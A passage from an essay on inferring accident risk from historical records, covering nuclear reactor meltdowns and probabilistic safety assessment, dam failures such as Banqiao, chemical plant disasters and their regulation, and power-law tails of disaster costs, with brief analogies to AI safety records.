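Raju thinks the record refutes them decisively. The argument uses the same kind of updating as the Beta distribution, but for a rate. Raju begins by treating all values of the true accident rate as equally likely, updates on n accidents in T reactor-years, and asks how probable it is that the true rate is no higher than the rate r that a manufacturer claims. When rT is small, the answer is approximately

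(rT)^(n+1) / (n+1)!

For the EPR, rT is about 0.011. With eight accidents, the probability that the claim is right is about 5 in 10^24. Counting Fukushima as one accident raises the probability to 3 in 10^18. Raju then assumes that safety improves steadily as the industry gains experience, and the probability rises to about 1 in 10^11.

These tiny numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. Raju assumes that safety has improved by a factor of at most 50 since the first commercial reactors. But the EPR's claimed rate is more than 700 times lower than the average rate in Raju's data, so this limit largely determines the result in advance. Also, none of the accidents involved an EPR. The calculation shows that the whole fleet cannot have been as safe as manufacturers say their new designs are. It doesn't show that the manufacturers' claims are false, only that experience doesn't support them.

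Raju also infers from reactor suppliers' behavior that they don't believe their own figures. If the core damage frequency of the Russian reactors at Kudankulam in India were 1 in 10 million, as claimed, insurance for the full liability under Indian law should cost about 2,500 rupees a year, a trivial sum. Yet suppliers resisted accepting even part of that liability. Raju may be right, but companies also avoid legal risks whose size they cannot predict, and the damage from a bad accident could be far above the legal cap.

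*Empirical Risk Analysis of Severe Reactor Accidents in Nuclear Power Plants* (Kaiser, 2012), by contrast, found the accident record compatible with a probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) for a typical German pressurised-water reactor. It counted only accidents at level 5 or above on the IAEA's seven-level scale, which left Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and estimated 21 severe accidents per 100,000 reactor-years, or about one every 4,800 reactor-years. The 95% interval runs from 4 to 62 accidents per 100,000 reactor-years, however, so the frequency calculated in the PSA could be several times too low and still be compatible with the record. An erratum (Kaiser, 2014) corrected some of the reactor-years but left the main results unchanged.

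Siu and colleagues object to the comparison itself. Dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as interchangeable, although PSA results for American plants alone differ by more than a factor of ten, and operators have made many improvements over the years. They also insist that "PRAs do not make predictions". A PSA gives only the odds of each outcome, just as a person who knows the odds for two dice does not predict that the next roll will be a seven. Sornette and colleagues add that specialists have long treated PSA as a basis for technical discussion, not as a measure of the true risk.

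The dice are a good comparison, but a long series of rolls can show that someone has the odds wrong. Differences between plants also do not explain an excess of accidents across the fleet, because if every plant's estimate were correct, the expected number of accidents would be the sum of the estimates. Siu and colleagues use such a sum themselves when they put the chance of core damage somewhere in the United States at about 0.5% a year.

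A more plausible explanation is that some accidents happened at plants the usual estimates didn't cover. Chernobyl and Chapelcross had graphite-moderated reactors, which differ greatly from the light-water reactors in most probabilistic safety assessments (PSAs). The American record, which consists of light-water reactors, contains one core-damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one accident over that period would be about 17%. So the case against PSA is strong for the world's fleet as a whole but fairly weak for American plants.

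Another test doesn't depend on the number of reactor-years. According to Sornette and colleagues, a large early release of radioactive material is typically about ten times rarer than core damage in PSAs, because the building around the reactor should contain the material. Two of Rose and Sweeting's four accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, released large amounts. If each accident had a one-in-ten chance of a large release, two or more of the four would have one only about 5% of the time. Four accidents is a small sample, though, and the PSA category covers only releases that come before emergency measures can protect people nearby.

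By the 3/n rule, a short accident-free record is weak evidence of safety. Indian officials called their country's record "impeccable" after 335 reactor-years of operation. Raju shows that even at one major accident per 1,000 reactor-years, a higher rate than any worldwide count in the table above, Indian reactors would probably have had none in the 394 reactor-years Raju counted. WASH-1400 made a similar point about roughly 200 American reactor-years without a core melt. A few accident-free years at an AI company are no stronger evidence of safety.

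### Accidents that are not independent

Simply dividing accidents by reactor-years gives a meltdown in 1961 the same weight as one in 2011. By this method, Fukushima raised the estimated accident rate by only 8%, because it added a single accident to nine earlier ones. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque thought this increase was too small. Most reactors run for decades, so the fleet changes little from year to year, and operators have much of the same knowledge and many of the same blind spots. An accident at one plant can therefore reveal a danger at others.

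They fitted a model in which older observations gradually lose weight. A parameter of 1 would mean that accidents in different years are independent and count equally. They estimated this parameter at 0.81, and a statistical test rejected independence. In this model, Fukushima raised the expected accident rate from 1 in 22,600 reactor-years to about 1 in 510, a 44-fold increase, although they describe it as tenfold in their abstract.

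The new rate is not far from one accident divided by the 433 reactors operating that year, so the model gives the previous half-century very little weight. That rate implies 0.85 expected meltdowns in the following year, but there have been none since. The paper's argument for dependence is more convincing than its estimate of the rate. A reasonable estimate probably rises by more than 8% but by much less than a factor of 44.

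### Whether operators learned

Safety in nuclear power should have improved with experience, as it did in aviation. There are too few core melts to show a trend, so Rose and Sweeting also looked at smaller accidents and incidents. They used one list from the *Guardian* and one from the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool.

The *Guardian* list has only 16 relevant events, and its accident rate stayed at about 1 per 1,000 reactor-years throughout. Sovacool's list has nearly a hundred, and its rate fell from 10 per 1,000 reactor-years in 1963 to 4 in 2010. If operators had learned nothing, a decline like this would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The decline was still slow, since the accident rate fell by a factor of only 2.5 while operating experience grew more than 150-fold. The risk of dying on an airliner fell 39-fold in roughly the same number of years.

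Neither list is close to complete. Between 1990 and 1992, the NRC received more than 6,600 reports of plants failing to operate as designed. American reactors account for more than half the events on Sovacool's list but only a quarter of the reactor-years, which may reflect a higher accident rate or better reporting. If reporting improved over time, the true accident rate may have fallen faster than the rate calculated from the lists.

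Other analyses find a single drop instead of a steady decline. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* finds that events costing more than $20 million became much rarer after Chernobyl, then occurred at a fairly constant rate. Sornette and colleagues, using Sovacool's data, estimate the drop at roughly 70%. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque do find a steady fall in core melts, but several of their early accidents happened at experimental reactors, so part of the trend may come from the end of those experiments.

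Reactor operators probably learned from accidents, though the evidence is much weaker than for airlines. They also had fewer accidents to learn from, since a core melt happens about once a decade worldwide, whereas airlines have several fatal accidents a year to investigate.

### How one wave defeated the safeguards at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake of magnitude 9 cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the electricity grid. The three operating reactors shut down automatically, and the emergency diesel generators started. Less than an hour later a tsunami more than ten metres high flooded the site. It disabled twelve of the thirteen generators and much of the equipment that distributed their power. The operators could not keep the fuel cool, and over the next few days the cores of all three reactors melted and radioactive material escaped.

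As in the example with two generators, the plant loses outside power, its generators fail, and the crew cannot restore electricity in time. Analysts had known for decades that this path was among the most dangerous, but they misjudged the likelihood that one event would cause all three failures. Raju shows how badly the assumption of independence fails here. If each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, exactly twelve of thirteen would fail in about one year in 85 billion.

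The risk of core damage depended on how often a wave high enough to flood the generators would reach the plant. If such a wave came once in 1,000 years and always led to core damage, the core damage frequency would be at least 1 in 1,000 per year, however many generators stood on the same low ground. Siu and colleagues concede that methods for assessing tsunamis and some other external hazards are less mature than those for failures inside a plant.

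Fukushima exposed other gaps in PSA. Sornette and colleagues point out that analysts usually assess one reactor at a time and assume that the plant is isolated from its surroundings and has a good safety culture. At Fukushima, the same crews had to deal with several damaged reactors side by side, in an area devastated by the earthquake and tsunami. PSA also usually includes only unintentional failures, so it leaves out anyone or anything that deliberately disables the safeguards.

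According to Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, nobody had documented waves above ten metres in the area when the plant was built in the 1960s, but researchers had done so by the 1980s. Neither the operator nor the Japanese regulator acted on this. They describe the regulator as captured by the companies it was supposed to supervise, relying on a report for Greenpeace, which campaigns against nuclear power. Even so, it is hard to find a favourable explanation for the decades of inaction. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque think it likely that several other plants around the world also stand in places now known to be more hazardous than their designers believed, and that their owners have not refitted them.

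## Dam failures and chemical plant disasters

American dams have accumulated about 5.6 million dam-years (a dam-year is one dam standing for one year), about 270 times the world's total of nuclear reactor-years. Their failure rate is still hard to measure, because most dams are small and nobody kept a systematic list of failures for much of their history. The records for chemical plants are worse, because nobody has counted the plants in most of the world.

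### How failure depends on age

*Estimated Rates of Failure for Dams in the United States* (Dupuis, de Melo and Rix, 2023) compares a database of past failures with the national inventory of more than 90,000 dams. It reports 2,694 failures, or 0.00048 per dam-year (about one in 2,100), counting every uncontrolled release of water, whether or not it hurt anyone. In another American database, the National Performance of Dams Program's *Dam Failures in the U.S.*, fewer than 4% of failures killed anybody. Together these figures imply roughly one fatal failure in 50,000 dam-years.

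| Age of dam | Share of dam-years | Failures | Failures per 10,000 dam-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 years | 8% | 829 | 18.3 |
| 5–10 | 8% | 310 | 6.9 |
| 10–20 | 16% | 316 | 3.6 |
| 20–50 | 41% | 613 | 2.6 |
| 50–100 | 23% | 548 | 4.3 |
| 100–200 | 4% | 136 | 6.1 |

A dam in its first five years is about seven times as likely to fail in a given year as one between 20 and 50 years old. The first filling of the reservoir is the first full test of the design and the ground underneath, and some dams fail during it.

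The National Performance of Dams Program puts only about 12% of failures in the first ten years, compared with 41% in the table. If 12% were right, young dams would be no more likely to fail in a given year than old ones, since the first ten years make up 16% of all dam-years. The gap may come from failures at dams of unknown age, which Dupuis and colleagues assigned ages in proportion to the known cases and the Program may not have counted toward the 12%. The 41% figure is more believable, because about half of the failures collected by the International Commission on Large Dams (ICOLD), an association of dam engineers, also happened in the first ten years.

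The rise in the failure rate after 50 years is less certain. Dupuis and colleagues find it only for dams made of earth or rock. Dams more than about a century old were all built before 1920, when designs were worse, so their high failure rate may partly reflect when they were built. Within each construction era, the failure rate seems to decline with age. A statistical model that included type, era and age also showed no late rise, although it could not have detected one confined to certain types of dam.

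Old dams are still a concern. ICOLD (2019) reports that most kinds of failure become less common after about thirty years, but that overtopping, in which floodwater runs over the crest, does not. Since 2000, nearly half of all failures have happened because the spillway, the channel that lets a flood past the dam, could not carry enough water. Many of these spillways were too small from the day the dam opened because the designers had little flood data, and it took decades for a large enough flood to arrive. So a dam can go fifty years without an accident and still have a serious flaw in its original design.

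### Are modern dams worse?

In the same American data, dams built before 1920 had 12 failures per 10,000 dam-years, those built between 1950 and 1970 had 1.9, and those built after 1990 had 14.4. Taken literally, these rates would mean that engineers now build dams less safely than they did before 1920.

Part of the explanation is that dams built after 1990 are all fairly young. If construction had been steady over the period and each dam had the average failure rate for its age, there would have been about 8.5 failures per 10,000 dam-years. Dupuis and colleagues attribute the large remaining gap mostly to better reporting and to the loss of many older records.

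If they are right, many records must be missing. Their model gives dams built after 1990 about five times the failure rate of dams of the same type and age built in 1950–70. Reporting alone could explain this only if the database were missing about four in five failures of the older group. Yet their correction for missing failures raised the total by only 6%. The correction assumes that the share of failures that kill people has never changed, which they call "dubious". They recommend treating their rates as rough orders of magnitude, and the true historical rate could well be several times higher than 0.00048.

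### Two answers about progress

According to ICOLD's best-known figures, which the International Hydropower Association repeats in *Dam safety*, 2.2% of large dams built before 1950 have failed, compared with less than 0.5% of those built later. But Evans and Rana, in *Historical frequency and impact of dam failures*, estimate that the cumulative failure rate of large dams has stayed between 1.2% and 1.8% since 1965.

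ICOLD's comparison is slightly biased against old dams because they have had longer to fail. Counting only failures within five years of construction corrects for this. The last column below is the product of two sets of percentages from ICOLD's 2019 update.

| Years of construction | Large dams built | Failed by 2018 | Failed within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1900 | 1,588 | 4.22% | 1.3% |
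| 1901–1925 | 2,220 | 3.29% | 1.7% |
| 1926–1950 | 3,567 | 1.15% | 0.5% |
| 1951–1975 | 12,349 | 0.59% | 0.35% |
| 1976–2000 | 11,105 | 0.29% | 0.17% |
| After 2000 | 2,641 | 0.38% | 0.38% |

The improvement remains after the correction. A large dam from the early twentieth century was about ten times as likely to fail in its first five years as one from the last quarter of the century. The rate appears to double for dams built after that, but this is based on ten failures, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. ICOLD also suggests that the internet has made recent failures easier to find.

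Much of the fall in the table happened before 1965, when Evans and Rana's data begin. Evans and Rana also use a different measure, dividing all failures since 1965 by all dams built since 1965. This ratio can stay flat while dams become much safer per year of operation. In the invented example below, construction and failures both halve every decade.

| Decade | Dams built | Failures | All failures so far ÷ all dams built so far | Failures this decade ÷ dams standing |
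|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,000 | 60 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Second | 2,000 | 30 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Third | 1,000 | 15 | 1.5% | 0.2% |

Evans and Rana found that dam construction has dropped by more than 90% since its peak in the 1970s and that failures have declined almost in proportion. Because so many dam failures happen in the first few years, a country that stops building dams will have fewer failures even if its engineers learn nothing. Some of the fall in the yearly failure rate is therefore due to an ageing stock of dams that survived those early years.

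China accounts for much of the remaining disagreement. Without China, Evans and Rana's rate drops to about 0.7%. ICOLD excluded nearly 24,000 Asian dams and 11 failures from its statistics as unreliable, because only 0.19% of Asian dams had reportedly failed, against roughly 1% elsewhere. Its list contains exactly 11 Chinese failures, so the progress it reports is for dams outside China. Evans and Rana try to include China by estimating the missing data. Rana describes this extrapolation in *Global Study of Tailings Dam Failures by Statistical and Remote Sensing Methods*, and it explains the wide range of 394 to 608 failures worldwide.

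Even 608 may be too low. *An analysis on laws of reservoir dam defects and breaches in China* (Zhang, Yang and Jiang, 2017) counts 3,529 breaches in China from 1954 to 2014. Nearly all were at small reservoirs, but a small reservoir can have a fairly tall dam. By the paper's percentages, about 720 of the failed dams were between 15 and 20 metres high, and ICOLD normally counts a dam as large from 15 metres. Some of these failed before 1965 or during construction, and the global study may define a large dam differently, but these differences seem unlikely to fully reconcile the numbers.

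China also had the steepest improvement in any of these records, from an average of 414 dam failures a year between 1973 and 1975 to 4.8 a year between 2000 and 2014. Zhang and colleagues credit better laws, repairs and management. But China built more than four-fifths of its reservoirs between the 1950s and the 1970s, many of them in political campaigns that put speed first. In a sample of 60 defective reservoirs, 20% had been built with little or no survey of the ground, and 70% had poor workmanship. More than a fifth of all breaches happened at dams that were unfinished or abandoned halfway through construction. Much of the fall must therefore come from the end of this rushed, careless construction.

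Dams continue to fail. The Liulan dam in Guangxi failed on 6 July 2026, and Xinhua's *State Council establishes special team to investigate deadly south China reservoir breach* (2026) reports 26 confirmed deaths. Liulan was a medium-sized reservoir, according to Xinhua's *South China's Guangxi raises flood response to top level after reservoir breach* (2026). Only five reservoirs of that class failed in 2000–2014.

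Worldwide totals for dam failures depend heavily on what counts as a failure. ICOLD lists 40 between 2000 and 2018, while *Dam Failure*, a page from the UN disaster risk office (UNDRR), gives more than 200 "notable" failures for 2000–2009 alone. The International Hydropower Association estimates an average of around 50 a year.

### Banqiao

ICOLD's percentages leave out the deadliest dam failure in history, that of the Banqiao dam in Henan province, China. The dam was completed in 1952. After cracks appeared, workers strengthened it to Soviet specifications, and it became known as the Iron Dam. Its designers had planned for a once-in-1,000-years storm, with 530 mm of rain in three days. In August 1975 a typhoon stalled over the region and dropped more than 1,600 mm in three days, according to the US Association of State Dam Safety Officials.

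Silt had partly blocked the gates. The flood cut the telephone lines, and telegrams permitting the operators to release more water never reached them. Early on 8 August the reservoir rose over the crest and washed the dam away. The same storm destroyed 61 other dams. China's official death toll is 26,000, and an early provincial estimate was 85,600. A group of senior officials later estimated 230,000 deaths, most of them from famine and disease in the following weeks. The government kept its reports on the disaster secret until 2005.

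The Association of State Dam Safety Officials cites an estimate that the storm was a 1-in-2,000-year event. This is hard to reconcile with the dam's 1,000-year design figure, since a storm three times as heavy should be far less than half as frequent. The designers had few rainfall records and probably badly underestimated how heavy a 1,000-year storm would be.

A 1-in-1,000-year standard protects less than people tend to assume, even when the storm estimate behind it is correct. A dam has a 2.3% chance of being hit by its 1,000-year storm within 23 years, which is how long Banqiao stood. Among a hundred dams in separate river basins, one would be hit about every ten years. Chen Xing, a government hydrologist, had opposed storing so much water in the region. He proposed twelve gates for another Henan dam, but an official considered that too cautious and cut the number to five. Chen later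 lost his job.

Like the three meltdowns at Fukushima, the 62 dam failures are evidence of only one extreme event. Its death toll also dominates every average. Evans and Rana attribute about 40,100 deaths to large dam failures between 1965 and 2020. That is less than half the provincial estimate for August 1975, so they presumably used a figure near the official toll. If so, one storm accounts for about two-thirds of the deaths in those 56 years, and a toll of 230,000 would make the total six times as high.

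### Why chemical plants have no agreed accident rate

Missing data on exposure can distort an accident rate as much as missing accidents can. Mining companies store wet waste, called tailings, behind dams. Evans and Rana found 303 reported failures of tailings dams since 1965 but could not establish how many such dams exist. The same 303 failures give a failure rate of 4.4% if there are 6,810 dams, but 1.5% if there are 20,230, which they think is closer to the truth.

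Nobody has even a range like this for chemical plants worldwide. *Challenges and opportunities for assessing global progress in reducing chemical accident risks* (Wood and Fabbri, 2019), by two researchers at the European Union's Joint Research Centre, describes the available data as very limited. Refineries, pesticide factories and ammonia cold stores differ from one another far more than airline flights do, so an average number of accidents per plant would be hard to interpret even if someone had counted the plants. Countries also set different thresholds for what companies must report, and many small releases never reach an official list.

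The nearest thing to a worldwide count comes from news reports. Wood (2020), in *Understanding our chemical accident risks*, presented the results of a media search by the Joint Research Centre:

| Region | Accidents, 2018–19 | Deaths | Deaths per accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD countries (mostly rich) | 1,415 | 318 | 0.2 |
| All other countries | 1,003 | 2,083 | 2.1 |

Accidents outside the OECD appear nine times as deadly as those inside it. Plants there may be more dangerous or closer to crowded housing. Journalists in rich countries may also report small fires that would go unnoticed elsewhere, which would lower the average death toll per reported accident in the OECD. The table doesn't show how much each explanation contributes. It also doesn't give accident rates for either group, because it has no data on exposure, such as the number of plants operating.

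Some countries have better data. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a Risk Management Program for plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) reports that these plants had 335 accidents with effects beyond the site between 2014 and 2023, or about 33 a year. The program covers roughly 12,000 plants, so a typical plant has about a 1-in-360 chance of such an accident each year. These effects can range from an order to stay indoors to deaths among neighbours.

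The European Union's eMARS database collects reports of major accidents from member states, usually a few dozen a year. Wood's media search found 372 chemical accidents in the European Economic Area in 2019, most of them presumably below the official threshold. Oil and chemical companies also publish accident rates, often as serious leaks per million hours worked. Unlike the counts above, these rates account for exposure, but hours worked is a questionable measure of it. If a company halves a plant's working hours through automation, its accident rate will seem to double even though the plant holds as much chlorine and has as many leaks as before.

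### Flixborough, Seveso and Bhopal

Three disasters within about ten years led to most of today's rules for chemical plants. Before the explosion at Flixborough, England, in June 1974, the operators had removed a cracked reactor and bridged the gap with a makeshift pipe that nobody had properly designed. The pipe gave way and released a cloud of flammable vapour, which exploded and killed 28 workers. This happened on a Saturday, and more people would probably have died on a weekday, when the offices were full.

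In July 1976 a runaway reaction at a plant near Seveso, north of Milan, spread dioxin over neighbouring towns. Nobody died immediately, but about 200 people, most of them children, developed a severe skin disease, and the authorities evacuated more than 700. The European Community responded in 1982 with the first Seveso directive, which required operators with large stocks of dangerous substances to identify their hazards, write safety reports, prepare for emergencies and inform the authorities of major accidents. Stricter versions replaced it in 1996 and 2012.

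On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. About 40 tonnes of toxic gas drifted over the city. The tank's cooling system was off, and the flare meant to burn escaping gas was out of service. Thousands of people died within days, and estimates of the eventual toll range from about 4,000 to well over 15,000. Union Carbide, the plant's American parent company, blamed sabotage, but many investigators reject that explanation.

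In response to the Bhopal disaster, Congress required companies in 1986 to disclose the chemicals they held, and in 1990 it ordered federal agencies to write accident-prevention rules. The agencies issued a process-safety standard for workers in 1992 and EPA's Risk Management Program in 1996. Companies now have to analyse their hazards and review every significant change to their equipment. Such a review could well have prevented the installation of the makeshift pipe at Flixborough.

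### Whether the rules worked

Official counts start too late for a comparison of accident rates before and after these rules, because the rules themselves introduced the first systematic measurements. The first Seveso directive created the European reporting system, and American plants began submitting accident histories because of the Risk Management Program.

There has been no chemical accident on the scale of Bhopal since, and one that large would have been in the newspapers even without a reporting rule. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if such accidents happened once in 50 years on average, a gap of 42 years would still occur by chance about 43% of the time. Smaller disasters have continued, including at plants under the strictest rules. In 2001 an explosion at a fertiliser plant in Toulouse, which the second Seveso directive covered, killed 31 people. According to a chapter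 from the Joint Research Centre, better understanding of chemical accidents has not necessarily led to a significant reduction in disasters.

Americans are now arguing over the same question. EPA strengthened its rules in 2024, then proposed in February 2026 to withdraw much of what it had added, citing a decline in accidents from 2014 to 2023 as a sign that the older rules were enough. The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, objects that accidents before the 2024 rule can't show whether that rule is useful. This is right, although a decline under the old rules weakens the case that new ones were urgent.

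By contrast, a campaign group found a rise in accidents reported to another federal agency, the Chemical Safety Board, and called serious ones "an almost daily occurrence", according to the trade magazine Painting & Coating Industry. The board began requiring these reports only in 2020, so some of the rise may come from companies getting used to the requirement. Inside Climate News' *Chemical Accidents Rise, Analysis Shows, as Trump Administration Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* reports that EPA stands by its analysis and aims to issue a final rule in late 2026.

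EPA (2026) proposes to remove requirements where "there is not specific data available" to show that they reduce releases. There are so few accidents that such data would be hard to obtain for almost any single requirement. If a rule prevented one accident in ten, the national count over five years would fall by 17, from about 168 to 151, but two such counts typically differ by about 18 through chance alone. A rule could therefore prevent several accidents a year, some of them deadly, without a detectable change in the totals. The same problem will arise with safety rules for AI companies, probably with fewer accidents to count.

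### Early and late years

The best-supported pattern in these records is that new dams are more dangerous than established ones. It holds for American dams of all sizes and for large dams around the world. Under-reporting could explain it only if failures of old dams went unreported much more often than failures of new ones. The records also support a tenfold improvement in safety between the dams of the 1900s and those of the 1980s, but that took about 75 years, which is slow compared with the gains in aviation.

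How this applies to AI depends on whether a new dam corresponds to AI as a whole or to each new model. If it corresponds to AI as a whole, AI is in its dangerous early years and will leave them as developers gain experience. If it corresponds to each new model, the danger persists, because few models stay in use long enough to get past their early period. Failures would then rise with the number of releases, as dam failures rose with construction. Dams give some support to both readings, since later designs were safer but each new dam still went through a risky early period.

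Failure counts for the late years are harder to interpret. A rise may reflect better reporting, as it probably does for American dams built after 1990, and a fall may reflect less construction. A long period without failures is also weak evidence against a flaw that only an extreme event can expose. Banqiao had held for 23 years, and its reputation was so good that officials gave it little attention while the water was rising.

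## How the size of disasters is distributed

One storm in August 1975 caused about two-thirds of the deaths that Evans and Rana attribute to large dam failures over 56 years. When a single event causes most of the deaths, the number of accidents is a poor guide to the harm they do. AI has never caused a global catastrophe, so estimating the risk of one from its smaller failures requires knowing how quickly accidents become rarer as they get larger.

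### Power laws

For many kinds of disaster, the answer is roughly a *power law*:

P(loss ≥ S) = C/S^μ

Here P(loss ≥ S) is the chance that an accident, once it happens, causes a loss of at least S. C is a constant, and μ is the *tail exponent*. A tenfold larger loss is 10^μ times rarer, which is 100 times if μ is 2, 10 times if it is 1, and about 3 times if it is 0.5. A lower exponent means a heavier tail, in which the few largest events account for more of the total harm.

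The variance, which measures the spread of losses, is infinite if the exponent μ is 2 or less, and the mean is also infinite if μ is 1 or less. Suppose μ is 1. Accidents costing $2–4 billion are then half as common as those costing $1–2 billion, but each costs twice as much, so both ranges add the same amount to the expected loss. Every further doubling adds that amount again, so the mean is infinite. If μ is below 1, each doubling adds more than the one before. The variance is infinite even for exponents between 1 and 2 because it depends on the squares of the losses, which give large accidents more weight.

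Real losses are finite, so when the mean is "infinite", the actual average depends on the largest possible loss, which past accidents may not show. The average of past losses slowly settles if the exponent is between 1 and 2, but tends to jump with each new record loss if the exponent is below 1.

*Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (Hanson, 2007) lists published exponents for deaths in several kinds of disaster: about 1.4 for floods and terrorist attacks, 0.58 for hurricanes, and 0.41 for earthquakes and wars. If these exponents held at every size, most of the expected deaths from war would come from wars that kill a large share of humanity, while floods on that scale would account for very few of the expected deaths from floods.

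### The cost of nuclear accidents

Sornette and colleagues fitted a power law to the costs of 99 nuclear events between 1952 and 2009, each of which had killed someone or done more than $50,000 of damage. The exponent was about 0.7 ± 0.1, and the curve showed no sign of bending down at the largest losses. They compared it with a 1970s curve from probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), on which the frequency of losses above $1 billion quickly becomes negligible. In the accident record, such losses were about a hundred times as frequent as the PSA curve implied.

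Part of this gap may arise because the PSA curve describes a hundred power reactors, while the list covers several kinds of nuclear facility around the world. Many of the list's costs are also estimates based on archives and news reports, and Sornette and colleagues themselves consider the list too unreliable to support policy recommendations. But a hundredfold gap seems too large to attribute entirely to problems with the data.

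They also found that the rate of events dropped by roughly 70% after Chernobyl but the distribution of sizes stayed the same, so an accident that did occur was as likely as before to become enormously expensive. (Their yearly counts, 3.6 events before Chernobyl and slightly more than 2 after it, imply a drop of only about 40% if one doesn't adjust for the growing number of reactors.) The same could happen to an AI company that prevented most incidents but got no better at containing the rest.

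The evidence that the tail stayed the same is fairly weak. Sornette and colleagues compared groups of about 25 events. An exponent of 0.7 estimated from 25 events has a standard error of about 0.14, so they could easily have missed a moderate change.

### How a small failure grows

To explain the heavy tail, Sornette and colleagues built a simple model of a cascade. An accident begins with some initial damage. With probability β it continues to another stage, and each stage adds Λ times as much damage as the stage before. If half of all accidents continue at each stage, and each stage costs four times as much as the last, then a loss four times as large is about half as likely. That is a power law with exponent 0.5. In general, when Λ is above 1, the exponent for large losses is

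μ = |ln β| / ln Λ

If Λ is below 1, each stage adds less damage than the last, and the total cannot exceed a fixed maximum. Whether an accident is limited can therefore depend on whether each failure does slightly more or slightly less damage than the one that triggered it.

Sornette and colleagues fitted β and Λ to both the PSA curve and the accident record. The last two columns below follow from their formulas.

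| Fitted to | β | Λ | Tail exponent | Chance that damage grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA curve | 0.90 | 1.05 | 2.2 | 1 in 4,400 |
| Accident record | 0.95 | 1.10 | 0.54 | 1 in 11 |

The exponent of 0.54 is lower than the 0.7 they measured directly, but the uncertainty in β and Λ is wide enough to cover both. They stress that raising each parameter by only about 5% turns a fairly safe-looking curve into an extremely dangerous one. The 5% figure makes the error sound smaller than it is, because the chance of stopping an accident at any given stage halves, from 10% to 5%.

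The model illustrates how an analyst could judge each step of an accident almost correctly and still be wrong about the worst outcomes by a factor of hundreds. It does not describe real accidents, because with the parameters fitted to the record, damage takes about 47 stages to grow 1,000-fold, far more than the handful of safety barriers in a reactor.

### Accidents too large for the curve

A larger list of nuclear accidents gave an even heavier tail. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 events from 1946 to 2014 and counted each death as a loss of $6 million. For events since 1980 that cost more than $20 million, the exponent μ was about 0.55. Fukushima, at $166 billion, accounted for nearly 60% of the cost of all 174 events. In a pure power law with μ below 1, the largest event typically makes up about 1 − μ of the total, which would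 be 45% here. According to *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015), a 60% share corresponds to an exponent of 0.4.

Like the earlier study, this one found no change in the distribution of sizes after Chernobyl, but it did find one around 1980, shortly after Three Mile Island. The median cost fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the tail became much heavier. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that better safety measures suppressed moderate accidents without preventing extreme ones. More complete reporting of small accidents could also have lowered the median. The heavier tail depends largely on Chernobyl, Fukushima and a 1995 accident at Tsuruga in Japan.

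Some events may be larger than even a power law would predict. Ouillon and Sornette (2012) call them "dragon-kings", partly because kings are far richer than the distribution of their subjects' wealth would predict. Wheatley and colleagues looked for dragon-kings among nuclear accidents, measuring the radioactivity released on a scale where each point means a tenfold increase. Releases that score between 2 and 5 fit a power law. The four larger ones, from Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and Kyshtym in the Soviet Union, all score between 7 and 8. This gap suggests that accidents may run out of control once they pass a certain size.

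A model that puts these four accidents in a separate group fits better, and chance alone would produce such an improvement about 4% of the time. But only 15 events were large enough for the test, and Three Mile Island is an odd member of the group. It scores 7.9, above Fukushima's 7.5, although Sornette and colleagues had left it out of their count of large releases because they considered its release small. The evidence for dragon-kings in the costs is weaker, since a result at least this strong would occur about 10% of the time if there were none. *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks* (Sornette and Ayoub, 2022) again reports a runaway group, using a much larger database of near misses. Sornette is an author of all these papers, so confirmation by other researchers would be valuable.

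Some of the same researchers have since become less critical of PSA. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) estimated the probability that each near miss would have led to core damage, then divided the sum of these probabilities by reactor-years. For American plants, the resulting rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island and is now close to PSA estimates. This agreement is partly to be expected, because the probabilities assigned to near misses come from PSA models. The paper still puts the average cost to society of a core-damage accident at about $100 billion and describes the risk as heavy-tailed. A PSA can therefore be roughly right about how often accidents happen while the largest accidents still account for most of the harm.

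### From $20 million to $100 trillion

A fitted curve also gives frequencies for losses that nobody has seen. Nuclear events costing at least $20 million happen about once a year. If their costs follow a power law with exponent μ, a loss of at least S happens once in (S / $20 million)^μ years on average. Since $1 trillion is 50,000 times $20 million, an accident costing at least $1 trillion would happen once in about 380 years if μ is 0.55, or once in about 1,950 years if μ is 0.7.

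The first three rows below use curves from the studies above. The first row includes the dragon-king effect by lowering the exponent to 0.4 above $1.1 billion, a level that 5 of the 59 events since 1980 exceeded. The last two rows use alternative curves that Wheatley and colleagues fitted to the whole period since 1946. One is a two-part power law, and the other is a *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. A lognormal can look like a power law over a wide range but falls faster at the largest losses.

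| Assumed distribution | Fukushima's cost ($166 billion) | $1 trillion | $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent 0.55, then 0.4 | once in 88 years | 180 years | 1,100 years |
| Exponent 0.55 | 140 | 380 | 4,800 |
| Exponent 0.7 | 550 | 1,950 | 49,000 |
| Exponent 0.27, then 0.87 above $800 million | 450 | 2,150 | 120,000 |
| Lognormal | 610 | 6,300 | 14 million |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of seven at Fukushima's cost and by a factor of nearly 13,000 at $100 trillion. We can't tell from the data which row is right, because they include one accident of Fukushima's size and nothing larger. Over the whole period, the lognormal and the two-part curve fitted about equally well, and both fitted clearly better than a single power law. The exponent of 0.4 comes from only five accidents and has a standard error of 0.19.

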